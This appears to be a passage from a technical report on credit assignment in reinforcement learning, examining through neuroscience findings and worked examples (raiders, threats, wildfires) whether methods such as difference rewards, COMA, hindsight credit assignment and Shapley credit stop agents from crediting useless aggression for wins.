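A causal world-model, a learned model of what causes what, could help sooner by changing what the agent thinks about when it wins. If the agent attributes the win to its rival's weakness, that explanation is the active thought and receives the credit. The human brain seems to do something similar. In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2024) scanned 20 people who chose between two shapes to obtain one of two gift cards. When the result appeared after a delay, activity in the outer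 orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a region important for memory, reflected which shape the person had chosen.

In a harder version, participants made another choice before they saw the result of the first. A region at the front of the brain then appeared to store the first choice for later use. The more clearly it did so, the more clearly the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus represented that choice when its result arrived. The analysis that had detected the earlier choice in the simpler version did not detect it in either the orbitofrontal cortex or the hippocampus. But a second analysis, trained to recognise each shape from brain activity while participants merely looked at it, detected the chosen shape in the left hippocampus.

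A world-model helps an agent assign credit only if the model is right. In a second experiment by Jocham and colleagues, rewards always came after a small random number of further choices, but participants received different explanations of the timing. They credited the current choice when told that it had produced the reward, and an earlier choice when told that the reward came from one or two choices back. Similarly, an agent that believed threats frighten rivals would credit its threats for wins they had not caused.

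Even a correct model may not prevent the mistake, because in Byrnes's account knowing a plan's consequences does not directly change its appeal. Taking cocaine can make a person crave it, but reading about it doesn't. An agent could likewise predict that a threat will not help and still be drawn to making one. Participants who had passed Ben-Artzi and colleagues' quiz were in a similar position. An agent might also influence its own credit assignment by choosing what to think about. If it already liked dominating others, it might dwell on the explanation in which its threat had won the contest.

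Designers could at least make the mistake easier to spot. Byrnes suggests keeping a separate value estimate for each source of reward, so that people can see which one makes a plan attractive. If an agent valued threats because it associated them with winning, but blocking them did not lower its win rate, the designers would know that it had misplaced the credit.

### Doubts about the account

Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine signals. Dudhabhate and Costa point out that many dopamine neurons do not signal reward prediction errors, and that dopamine supports learning even without reward. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* suggests that abnormal dopamine activity could distort credit assignment for every kind of experience. If so, dopamine may shape both the brain's model of the world and its values, and a false link between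 threats and wins could form in either.

According to a rival theory called ANCCR, the brain looks back from a reward to find its causes. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that dopamine responses to a signal for reward appeared after about 25 trials without the reward, while the dip in dopamine at the missing reward appeared only after about 107 such trials. Standard TD learning predicts that the two develop together or that the dip comes first, though a modified version might fit these results. However, *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* argues that dopamine does carry a TD error.

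The two camps also disagree about how to interpret the effects of free rewards. Qian and colleagues found that free rewards weaken a learned link between a signal and a reward more when no signal comes before them, and took this as evidence for forward-looking predictions. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated different signals as equivalent, which would protect the original link whenever some signal came before the free reward.

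The dispute matters less for useless threats than one might expect. A simple backward-looking learner would compare how often threats come before wins with how often the player threatens overall. In the basic contest both figures are 50%, so the learner would give the threat no credit. In the sighted contest, 65% of wins (39 of 60) follow a threat, although the player threatens only half the time, so the hidden factor would mislead this learner too.

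Byrnes's rule does not obviously explain why Walton and colleagues' monkeys credited a reward to choices they made after it, unless some memory of the reward was still active. Tang and colleagues did not find this effect in mice, possibly because the species or the tasks differ. None of the experiments measured whole thoughts, and Byrnes offers the rule only as an approximation.

None of these experiments involved aggression either. The animals and people in them chose pictures, colours and harmless movements, and brains may learn about fighting differently. One reason to think so is that dopamine stimulation made the losing mice that Dai and Lin describe fight back more, regardless of when it was given.

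## How do counterfactual baselines and difference rewards measure what an aggressive act added?

Both methods compare what a team earned with what it would have earned had one member acted differently. A difference reward replaces that member's act with a fixed default act, while a counterfactual baseline averages over all the acts the member might have chosen. If an attack made no difference, an exact comparison gives it zero credit after a win as well as after a loss. In practice, the answer depends on whether the comparison comes from a replay of the game or from a learned critic, and on what takes the attack's place. (The figures for the raid below are calculations, not published results.)

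### A raider on a team that shares one reward

Suppose three agents on a team share a reward of 1 if the team wins and 0 if it loses. Two of them do all the work, and the team wins with probability 0.6. The third, the raider, tosses a coin to decide whether to wait or attack a rival who plays no part in the game. Neither choice affects the result.

After a win, the shared reward credits the raider's attack with 1, as if the raider had won the game alone. Subtracting the plain value baseline of 0.6 leaves a credit of 0.4 after a win and −0.6 after a loss. These average to zero, but each game still shifts the raider's policy because of something its teammates did.

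A larger team makes this worse. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe the shared reward as a signal that other agents' acts increasingly dilute as the team grows. Suppose each attack subtracts 0.05 from the team's reward. With one pair of teammates, detecting this loss takes about 770 trials of each act, as in the costly contest. If the reward summed the wins of 20 such pairs, it would take about 15,000.

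### The team's reward without the attack

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed a remedy in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* in 1999. Each agent receives a difference reward:

D = G(a, others) − G(c, others)

Here G is the team's reward, a is the agent's act, c is the default act, and "others" is what everyone else did. Wolpert and Tumer called this difference the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. If the default is to wait, the raider's attack earns 1 − 1 = 0 after a win and 0 − 0 = 0 after a loss.

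The second term does not depend on the agent's own act, so an act that raises D raises the team's reward by the same amount. An agent therefore cannot improve its own score at the team's expense. Tumer and Wolpert show that this holds for any default act.

The choice of default does, however, affect how much credit an act appears to deserve. Suppose the default is to remove the raider from the game, and its teammates win only half the time without it because it also serves as a lookout. A useless attack and waiting then both earn 0.1 on average, so learning still doesn't favor the attack on average. But a developer would be wrong to read the 0.1 as the attack's contribution, because it measures what the raider's presence added.

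Tumer and Wolpert's other version, the "aristocrat utility", needs no default. It subtracts the average reward the team would have earned across the agent's possible acts. The raider stays in the game throughout this comparison, so its work as a lookout cancels out. In one of their tests, 100 agents each decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, with the goal of making the set's errors cancel out. Agents that received the aristocrat utility did best, while those that shared the team's reward struggled to learn.

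### Replaying the game with the same luck

Computing a difference reward exactly requires the result of a game that was never played. A simulator can provide it by replaying the game with the raider waiting, as in the test of a finished agent. The replay has to use the same chance events as the original game.

If the replay uses fresh random draws, the teammates may win the original game and lose the replay, or the reverse. Each happens in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of games, so the useless attack gets a credit of +1 or −1 in 48% of games. The variance of its credit is 0.48, twice the variance under the plain value baseline. A replay with fresh random draws is therefore a poor substitute for a baseline unless one averages over many replays.

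| How the raider's attack gets its credit | After a win | After a loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Shared reward minus the value baseline | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| One replay, fresh luck | +1 or 0 | −1 or 0 | 0 |
| One replay, same luck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual baseline, accurate critic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual baseline, critic overvalues the attack by 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

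(The last two rows belong to a method called COMA, which the next part explains.)

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) introduces TWICE, a method for replaying attempts by language models that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. A model can choose each token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. TWICE labels these numbers by the turn, line and position where the model uses them. It then replaces one turn, such as a search query, with an alternative and continues the attempt with the original numbers.

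One study checked the credit for 1,036 decisions against the average results of 128 further runs per decision. Among decisions that changed the chance of success by at least 0.05, GRPO's whole-episode credit had the wrong sign 31.8% of the time. Replays with new random draws reduced this to 21.7%, and replays with the same random draws reduced it to 6.9%. Averaged over seven sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 37.4% correctly when trained with GRPO's credit, 40.3% with credit from new-draw replays and 42.7% with credit from same-draw replays. Both kinds of replay needed about 70% more generated text than GRPO.

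The labels matter because a replay can easily end up at the wrong point in the sequence of random numbers. When Surio and colleagues used a single random seed for the whole attempt, a replacement of a different length shifted all the later numbers, and 14.8% of the credit had the wrong sign. Similarly, in the raid, if the game draws a random number to decide whether an attack hits, the teammates get different random numbers in the replay where the raider waits, and the useless attack may again appear to have won or lost the game.

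Same-luck replay is also most precise for acts that change little, because the two versions then tend to stay identical. The correlation between the results of an act and its replacement was 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect and 0.21 for those with a large effect. The method therefore suits useless attacks especially well, provided that the game can be replayed. Live websites and human opponents usually can't be returned to an earlier state.

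### COMA puts a critic in place of the replay

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, introduced a method, COMA, for games without such a simulator. A central critic learns to predict the team's return from the full state of the game and everyone's acts. The agents need it only during training. The advantage of agent i is

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ))

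where s is the state, a is the set of acts that the agents chose, a₋ᵢ is the same set without agent i's act, and hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far. The sum runs over each act a′ᵢ that agent i could have chosen, weighted by how likely its policy was to choose it. This has the same form as the aristocrat utility. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes COMA as computing a difference reward from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

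An accurate critic values the raider's attacking and waiting at 0.6 each, so the attack's credit is 0.6 − (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0. The credit is zero after either a win or a loss because the critic's estimate replaces the actual result. The plain value baseline removes only the expected part of the team's success, whereas COMA also removes the part due to luck.

The critic's network takes the other agents' acts as input and outputs a value for each act the agent in question could take, so a single calculation provides every term in the formula. A network with a separate output for every combination of acts would be impractical, since eight agents with 20 acts each have 25.6 billion combinations.

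The average that COMA subtracts does not depend on which act the agent chose, so it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. This also solves a problem with the aristocrat utility, which depends on the agent's own policy. An agent that learns values from such a reward finds that the reward changes whenever its policy does, but in a policy gradient the policy-dependent part averages out.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the computer game StarCraft. With five soldiers a side, the agents won 81% of battles, compared with 71% when the same kind of critic used an ordinary value baseline. These win rates are weak evidence about useless aggression because the shared reward also counted damage and kills, so an attack that hurt an enemy added to the reward even if the battle was already decided.

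### A small error in the critic

Suppose the critic correctly values waiting at 0.6 but wrongly values attacking at 0.7. When the raider attacks half the time, the average is 0.65, so attacking gets +0.05 and waiting gets −0.05. Every game then makes the raider more likely to attack, whether it attacked or waited and whether the team won or lost. At a step size of 1, its attack rate would rise from 50% to 90% in about 130 games. This error would push every raider toward attacking, whereas with the plain value baseline the direction depends on chance.

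Even if each attack subtracted 0.05 from the team's reward, the error would leave the critic's estimated value for attacking at 0.65, still above its estimate for waiting.

Experience should correct this error, because a raider that attacks often gives the critic many attack results to learn from. If the critic instead undervalued waiting by 0.1, the error would last longer, because the raider, much like the greedy agent, would rarely wait.

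### Simulated wildfires

Moghaddasi (2026) compared replays against a COMA-style critic in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire that spreads randomly across a 64-by-64 grid for up to 100 steps. At each step, every agent chooses one of 20 combinations of a move and a way of fighting the fire. The simulator can save its state at any moment, including that of its random number generator, and run again from there.

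To compute an agent's difference reward, Moghaddasi repeated a single step without that agent's firefighting and measured how much more burned, keeping everything else the same, including the chance events in the fire's spread. A simpler local reward rewarded agents for treating cells on or next to the fire. Moghaddasi trained the agents with a multi-agent version of PPO, using eight runs for each kind of credit, and tested them on 30 new fires. The burn score measures how long cells burned, up to a cap, averaged over the map.

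| Source of credit | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for work near the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replays | 20.9% |
| COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the others in all eight pairs of runs with matching random seeds. It also still beat the shared reward when Moghaddasi changed the rules about water and firebreaks. The local reward is like crediting a raider for every hit, because agents earned it even for work that saved nothing or that a teammate had already done.

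Using the same luck was essential here too. In a separate test, replays with fresh luck made the variance of the credit 934 times larger. Firefighting in this simulator can never make a fire burn more, yet almost half of the credits from those replays were negative, compared with none when the luck was kept the same.

Moghaddasi then checked four of the trained critics. From eight saved moments per critic, the simulator replayed each of an agent's 20 actions to the end of the fire 16 times, using the same chance events for all 20. The critics predicted the team's return well, accounting for 91% to 95% of its variation, but the credit they gave to single actions was 9 to 16 times too large. A less noisy comparison, using 64 replays from moments earlier in the fire, found it was 20 to 42 times too large.

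The cases most relevant to useless attacks are those in which none of the 20 actions changed the result in any replay. Depending on the critic, these made up 19 to 47 of the 64 cases, and the critics still assigned credit in them. Most of the saved moments came late in the fire, when there was probably little left to influence. A critic could similarly credit a needless final attack in a game that was already decided.

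A critic can fail in this way because it learns from the team's return, which depends much more on how the fire spreads than on what one agent does. It can predict that return well and still be wrong about the small differences in value between one agent's actions. Moghaddasi also proves that a critic can perfectly fit the results of the chosen actions while the values of the other actions remain undetermined, unless its structure constrains them. The trained critics ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, and so did untrained critics of the same design.

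The inflated size of the credit need not harm learning by itself, since PPO rescales credit before using it, but rescaling cannot remove credit for actions that did nothing. It is unclear whether the critics even ranked the actions correctly, because the results were too noisy to tell, even with 256 replays per action. Four of the eight policies trained with the critic had also stopped changing. A limit on the policy's action scores had allowed this, but removing it did not help. The retrained agents scored 27.3%, compared with 26.6% for agents trained alongside them on the shared reward. This kind of critic failed at this task, but a COMA critic can work elsewhere, as it did in StarCraft.

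If a fire lasts 100 steps, using one-step replays to credit eight agents at every step takes up to 800 extra steps of simulation. Running each of those replays to the end of the fire just once would take about 40,000. Moghaddasi therefore used the short replays for training and the long ones only for checking critics. But a firebreak gets no credit in a one-step replay for the spread it blocks later.

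### Removing one language model from a team

When language models work as a team, a developer can remove one member and see whether the rest still succeed. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of models that solved mathematics problems. A Thinker wrote out its reasoning, and a Solver read it and gave the answer. The Thinker's credit was the pair's reward minus the reward the Solver earned by answering alone, so the Thinker earned nothing if the Solver was right with and without the reasoning. The Solver needed a different kind of credit, because removing the Solver would leave no answer to check.

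On 500 test problems like those used in training, this credit raised accuracy over the shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models trained with GRPO. Results on other tests were mixed. On one set of competition problems, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. With a different training algorithm, one model's accuracy on the 500 problems fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the new credit used extra computation, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence. The Solver's two answers can also differ by luck, just as outcomes can when a game is replayed with fresh chance events.

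In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out another problem with removal. It changes what the remaining models read, and a Solver that receives no message may behave differently from one that receives a poor message. They prove that this shifts the credit of every message an agent could have written at that point by the same amount, and that more runs do not reduce the shift. The ranking of those messages stays correct, but comparisons between agents may not. The lookout example has the same flaw, since removing the raider adds 0.1 to the credit of both attacking and waiting.

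Their own method, C3, keeps the agent in the team. It samples several messages the agent might have written, lets the rest of the team finish after each one, and compares each message's average result with the others'. In a team of two, with four runs per message, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate reference based on 16 runs. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, while a critic trained on the same runs as C3 reached only 0.29.

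Teams trained with C3 were also more accurate, averaging 82.8% on the same 500-problem test over five training runs, compared with 74.5% for a shared score and 69.3% for a critic. C3 took little computation in this small team, because a replay starts at the message being evaluated and reuses everything before it. It generated 10 messages per problem, while the other methods generated 16.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the credit was reliable by splitting the runs for each message into two halves and comparing how the halves ranked the messages. The correlation was 0.64 for the first agent in a team of two but 0.01 for the first agent in a chain of ten, where the choice of message made almost no difference to the final answer. The randomness in the two halves was independent, so the credit in the long chain was nearly all noise. That noise would average out over many problems, but a single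 update could still reinforce a message that hardly mattered.

### Attacks that work through a rival's reaction

An attack may have no immediate effect and still provoke or frighten a rival into acting differently later. Suppose the raider's rival stays out of the game unless attacked, but joins in a few steps after an attack and lowers the team's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5. The attack then deserves a credit of −0.1 on average. A replay of a single step gives it zero, because the rival has not yet reacted.

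A longer replay can have the same flaw if it repeats the rival's recorded moves. The rival then joins the game even in the version where the raider waits, and both versions end the same way. Measuring the rival's reaction requires letting the rival respond to what happens in each version. Moghaddasi's long replays do this for teammates, whose actions stay fixed only at the moment in question, and C3 does it for the models that read a message. To do it for a rival, the simulator needs a copy of the rival's policy.

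Wolpert and Tumer proposed an early way to handle delayed effects in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, a paper on routing traffic through a network. They reset the agent's act and everything it later affected to a fixed null state. In the raid, this would mean cancelling the rival's counterattack along with the attack that provoked it. It is hard to know what the act affected, and a null state may be no more realistic than a team without its lookout.

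COMA's critic does not need a copy of the rival because it learns from returns that already include the rival's reactions. If the critic is accurate and the returns extend far enough, it can therefore learn that the attack is worth only 0.5.

### Why aggression that wins keeps its credit

Suppose the raider's target guards the prize, and attacking it raises the team's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. If the attack never turns a win into a loss, a same-luck replay gives it a credit of 1 in 20% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.2. When the raider attacks half the time and waits otherwise, COMA gives attacking a credit of +0.1 and waiting −0.1. Once the raider attacks in 90% of games, the credits become +0.02 and −0.18. The credit for attacking shrinks as the raider attacks more often, but it stays 0.2 above the credit for waiting, so training continues to favour attacking.

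Accurate credit may even make such a raider aggressive sooner, because its learning signal is less noisy. The difference reward favours exactly the acts that raise the team's reward, so if the team's reward doesn't count harm to rivals, the difference reward doesn't either.

An effective attack can lose its credit when it is redundant. If two raiders attack the guard and either attack would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so both earn zero. This is the two-assassins problem, but learning mostly corrects it here. If each raider attacks half the time, each attack earns 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 on average. If one raider stops attacking, the other's attacks earn the full 0.2.

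To discourage attacks that work, a designer has to change the reward. If each attack subtracts an amount h from the team's reward, the attack on the guard earns 0.2 − h on average. With a penalty of 0.05, the attack still earns 0.15, and only a penalty above 0.2 would discourage the raider from making it. Difference rewards apply the penalty only to the raider. When the simulator tests a teammate's act, the raider's attack takes place in both versions of the game, so the penalty cancels out for the teammate. With a shared reward, all three agents would lose h.

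Useless attacks need a penalty too if they are already a habit. A same-luck replay gives them zero credit, which keeps luck from strengthening the habit but doesn't weaken it. With a penalty of 0.05, each useless attack earns exactly −0.05, so the raider's preference for attacking can only fall. At a step size of 1, its attack rate would drop from 50% to 10% in about 270 games. Under the plain value baseline, more than a quarter of agents with the same penalty and step size would have reached 90% before falling to 10%. The small penalty is enough because the useless attack gains nothing. Stopping the attack on the guard as well would lower the team's win rate from 80% to 60%.

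## Can looking back from the win identify the acts that mattered?

Once a game is over, a learner has information that the agent lacked when it acted, such as who won and perhaps how strong the rival was. Several methods use this information to assign credit. With accurate estimates, they give a useless threat less undeserved credit than a plain baseline does, and some give it none. But a win is also evidence about the rival, so a learner that looks back can credit a threat that merely accompanied a weak rival. (The figures for the contest are again calculations, not published results.)

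### How likely was the threat, given the win?

Suppose someone hears only that an agent won and has to guess whether it threatened. If threats help, the news of the win makes a threat more likely than it was beforehand. If they don't, the news is no help in guessing. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, built a family of methods on this comparison. One version gives an act a, taken in situation x and followed by return z, a credit of

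(1 − π(a | x) / h(a | x, z)) × z

Here π is the probability the policy assigned to the act beforehand. The hindsight probability h is the probability that the agent took the act, given that the return was z.

In the basic contest, half of all wins follow a threat, so π and h are both 0.5 and the credit is zero. The credit is also zero after a loss, because the return is zero. An agent with the exact probabilities would therefore get no random updates from any game, so luck could not make it threaten habitually.

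Suppose the player chooses between threatening and waiting by coin toss, and its threats frighten rivals, so it wins 78% of the time after a threat and 42% after waiting. Threats then come before 65% of its wins. A threat followed by a win gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.65 = 0.23, and waiting followed by a win gets 1 − 0.5/0.35 = −0.43. Averaged over wins and losses, the credits are +0.18 for threatening and −0.18 for waiting, which are the true advantages.

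The sighted player leaves exactly the same record, although its threats do nothing. A learner that studies its games without seeing the rivals' strength also finds that 65% of wins follow a threat, and wrongly credits the threat with 0.23 each time. The same confounding misleads a critic. The error disappears if the learner can see the rivals' strength, because the player threatens 80% of weak rivals and 80% of its wins against them follow a threat.

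A different error arises if the policy π depends on the rival's strength but the estimate of h does not. Against a weak rival, π is 0.8 and h is 0.65, so a threat followed by a win gets a credit of −0.23. Against a strong rival, π is 0.2 and h is still 0.65, so the credit is +0.69. Training would make the player threaten strong rivals more and weak rivals less until it threatened both equally often.

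### Estimating the hindsight probability

An agent has to learn h from its own games, usually by training a network to predict the act from the situation and the outcome. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this can be easier than modelling the whole environment, because there are usually far fewer acts than situations. But early luck can distort the estimate. If 12 of an agent's first 20 wins follow a threat, it will estimate h at 0.6. At a step size of 1, that estimate pushes the agent towards threatening by about 0.06 per game on average, five times the push against threats in the costly contest. The error shrinks only as more wins correct the estimate.

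The estimate also has to follow a policy that keeps changing. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, found that the version described below, which uses later situations, had trouble keeping up. If the agent in the basic contest threatened 60% of the time while its estimate of h stayed at 0.5, each win after a threat would give the threat a credit of −0.2 and push the agent back towards its old behaviour. That would slow both the drift towards useless threats and useful learning. With perfect hindsight probabilities, the method clearly beat ordinary credit assignment on all of Schubert's tasks. Starting the estimate from the policy itself also helped. This is the right starting point for a useless threat, because π/h then begins at 1.

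In the costly contest, a win pays 0.95 after a threat and 1 after waiting, so the exact return shows which act the agent took. This violates the formula's assumption that either act could have led to each possible return. The formula credits each win after a threat with (1 − 0.5) × 0.95 = 0.475, and it estimates the disadvantage of threatening as 0.025 instead of the true 0.05.

The other version avoids this problem by treating the immediate reward separately. It weights each later reward by how much more likely the act looks once the agent has reached the situation where the reward arrives:

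Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + E[Σ γᵏ × h(a | x, xₖ) / π(a | x) × Rₖ]

Here r(x, a) is the immediate reward, xₖ is the situation k steps later, Rₖ is the reward received there, and E is the average over games played with the current policy. If the final situation is simply "won", the ratio is 1 and the formula gives the correct values, −0.05 + 0.6 = 0.55 for threatening and 0.6 for waiting. A single win also updates the values of both acts, not just the one the agent chose. But a greedy agent could not use this to escape its habit, because the formula requires the agent to choose each act sometimes.

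Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a task in which the first choice determined the final reward and random rewards arrived in between. The version that used later situations performed best despite the noise. The version that used the whole return did about as well as ordinary policy gradient, because the return it used included the random rewards.

### COCOA looks at the reward instead of the situation

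Later situations can contain too much information about what the agent did. Suppose the final screen shows that the agent used up its ammunition on a threat. The hindsight probability of the threat is then 1 and the ratio is 2, so each win after a threat counts double for threatening and not at all for waiting. The averages are still correct, but the credit is noisy again because of a detail that had nothing to do with the win.

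COCOA, a method that Meulemans and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces this problem. According to *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), it measures an act's contribution to the rewarding event and not to the situation in which the reward arrives. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li and colleagues give its weight for an act as

P(event | situation, act) / P(event | situation) − 1

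In the basic contest, the rewarding event is the win, and the weight is 0.6/0.6 − 1 = 0, whatever the final screen shows. When a learner watches the sighted player but cannot see strength itself, the weight is 0.78/0.6 − 1 = 0.3. COCOA ignores irrelevant details of the outcome, but it cannot correct for a cause the learner does not observe, such as strength.

### Asking a language model to look back

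A language model can estimate the hindsight probability without a separate network. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the model the outcome of an attempt and has it estimate how likely each earlier act was. The method relies on the model's general knowledge to identify the acts that led to the outcome.

That knowledge may be wrong. A model that treats threats as effective might put the probability of a threat at 0.7 given a win in the basic contest. The ratio would then be 1.4, making the threat appear to be worth 0.84 instead of 0.6. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from causal contribution.

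### A baseline that uses what came to light later

Mesnard and colleagues' counterfactual credit assignment keeps the ordinary policy-gradient update but lets the baseline use information that emerges after the act. In their soccer example, Alice learns during the game how good Megan is. A baseline that accounts for Megan's skill already predicts the win, so the win does little to reinforce Alice's mistakes.

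If the agent in the basic contest learns the rival's strength after each game, the baseline becomes 0.9 against weak rivals and 0.3 against strong ones.

| Result | Chance | Credit with the plain baseline | Credit with the later baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a weak rival | 0.45 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Lost to a weak rival | 0.05 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Beat a strong rival | 0.15 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Lost to a strong rival | 0.35 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

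Later information about the rival's strength reduces the variance of the credited return from 0.24 to 0.15. At a step size of 1, the agent would take about 160 games on average to drift to 90% threatening or 90% waiting, compared with about 100 under the plain baseline. The drift slows but does not stop, because the rival's strength does not fully determine who wins. A surprising win, such as one against a strong rival, reinforces a useless threat more than it would under the plain baseline.

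Mesnard and colleagues prove that such a baseline leaves the average update correct and never increases the variance of the credit, as long as the later information is independent of the act given what the agent observed when it acted. The rival's strength meets this condition in the basic contest, since the agent chose by coin toss and its threat could not change how strong the rival was.

"The rival fled" fails the test if threats make rivals flee. Suppose rivals flee after 80% of threats and 20% of waits, and the agent wins 90% of games in which the rival flees and 30% of the others. Threatening therefore wins 78% of games and waiting wins 42%. A baseline that includes whether the rival fled is 90% if it did and 30% if it didn't. This matches the average result after either act, so the threat gets zero average credit, although it caused most of the flights. Mesnard and colleagues compare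 this failure to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes to chance an outcome it caused.

They also derive a correction that doesn't require independence, which multiplies the baseline by π divided by the probability of the act given the later information. In this example, it restores the true average credit of +0.18 for threatening and −0.18 for waiting. But it also adds noise, raising the average squared credit to about 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the plain baseline.

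### Learning which information is safe

A designer who knows the game can choose safe information by hand. Otherwise the agent has to learn which information is safe. In the method Mesnard and colleagues tested, one network summarises the whole game and another predicts the agent's act from that summary. Training rewards the first network for predicting the return and penalises it when its summary helps the second network predict the act.

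On a simple problem with a single decision, this method kept learning well as the researchers added random noise to the reward, while ordinary policy gradient got much worse. But the method did worse with very little noise than with more. Some information about the act had leaked into the summary, so the method counted part of the act's effect on the reward as luck. Weakening the penalty made this problem much worse.

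In a longer test with three rooms, the agent could pick up a key in the first, collect apples in the second, and use the key to open a door in the third for a reward of 1. Each apple was worth either 1 or 10, depending on the episode, so the reward for the door was easy to miss. The new method quickly learned to take the key, whereas an ordinary actor-critic agent needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. Both versions of hindsight credit assignment also did worse than the new method. When every apple was worth 1, the new method and the actor-critic agent both solved the task.

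The penalty has a drawback when a hidden factor guides the act. If a learner watches the sighted player but finds out strength only after the game, that information would correct the learner's estimate. But the penalty would tend to remove strength from the summary, because strength also helps predict whether the player threatened, and the penalty applies to causes of the threat as well as effects.

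### Imagining the same game with a different act

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026), the most recent work in this line, in effect replaces a same-luck replay with a learned model. The model takes what happened and predicts how it would have changed if the agent had acted differently while the chance events stayed the same. The average return of these predicted games becomes the baseline. In the basic contest, an accurate model that held all the luck fixed would predict the same result for a threat and a wait, so the credit would be zero in every game.

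Such a model can be easier to learn than one that generates new games from scratch, because it can copy everything the act did not affect. Kim and colleagues tested this with a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over or ducks under random obstacles. An agent trained with imagined alternatives hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for one whose baseline came from games generated from scratch. The second figure is an average over 15 runs that varied widely, so a few bad runs may explain much of the gap.

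The theory assumes that chance events at different steps are independent. A hidden factor that lasts through the game, such as a rival's strength, breaks this assumption and may influence both the acts and the outcome. Kim and colleagues leave that case for future work.

### RUDDER shares out the reward as the prediction changes

Other methods divide the final reward among all the steps of a game. According to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), the method introduced in *RUDDER* (2018) trains a network with a memory to predict an episode's return, then credits each step with the change in the prediction at that step.

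In the basic contest, the prediction is 0.6 both before and after a threat, so the threat gets no credit. If the game then reveals that the rival is weak, the prediction rises to 0.9 and that step gets 0.3. The method gives this credit whether the agent or luck caused the change. An agent that threatens just as the rival's weakness becomes visible would get 0.3 for its threat, and would lose 0.3 if the rival turned out to be strong. Li and colleagues make the same general criticism of methods that learn credit from sequences. A hidden factor can distort RUDDER's credit too. If a learner watches the sighted player but can't see the rival's strength, its prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.78 as soon as the player threatens.

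### Counterfactual Shapley credit

Li and colleagues divide the reward by replaying the game with different sets of acts replaced. Their method borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the acts in one game. For any set Z of acts, let f(Z) be the actual return minus the return of a replay that replaces the acts in Z. In a game of T acts, the credit for act t is

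φₜ = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z ∪ {t}) − f(Z)]

where |Z| is the number of acts in Z, and the sum runs over every set Z that leaves out act t. In other words, one replaces the acts one by one, notes how much the return falls when act t goes, and averages this over every possible order. The credits add up to the actual return minus the return with every act replaced.

The Shapley value handles redundant attacks better than removing one act at a time. Suppose an agent always attacks twice, either attack is enough to win, and removing an attack means replacing it with waiting. A difference reward would give both attacks zero. The Shapley value averages over both orders of removal. In each order, the agent still wins after the first removal but not after the second, so each attack receives 0.5. A useless third act receives nothing.

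In training, the replacement acts come from the agent's own policy. A replay reuses the recorded chance events while its situation and act match the original. Once either differs, the replay draws new chance events, and the agent chooses its later acts afresh unless the game returns to a recorded situation. Li and colleagues justify this by assuming the chance events for different situations and acts are independent. They point out that any environment of the usual kind can be described this way without changing its best policy.

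The choice of description still affects the credit in a single game. Suppose a replay of the basic contest restores the rival's strength. Half the time the policy chooses the same act again, and the result stays the same. When it chooses a different act, the replay draws a new result, which differs from the original in 18% of games against weak rivals and 42% against strong ones. A useless threat therefore gets a credit of +1 or −1 in 15% of games. The variance is 0.15, the same as for a baseline that uses the rival's strength, whereas a replay with all the same luck would give zero credit every time. The guarantee that useless acts get no credit doesn't apply here, because under this description a threat and a wait each have their own luck.

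### What SkillLuck tests

In SkillLuck, the small decision problem from the start of the report, the first act leads either to a skill branch, where the last act decides the reward, or to a branch where a coin flip decides it. Under random play, a win on the skill branch gives the first act a Shapley credit of 0.125 and the last act 0.375. These credits sum to 0.5, which is the reward of 1 minus the average reward of 0.5.

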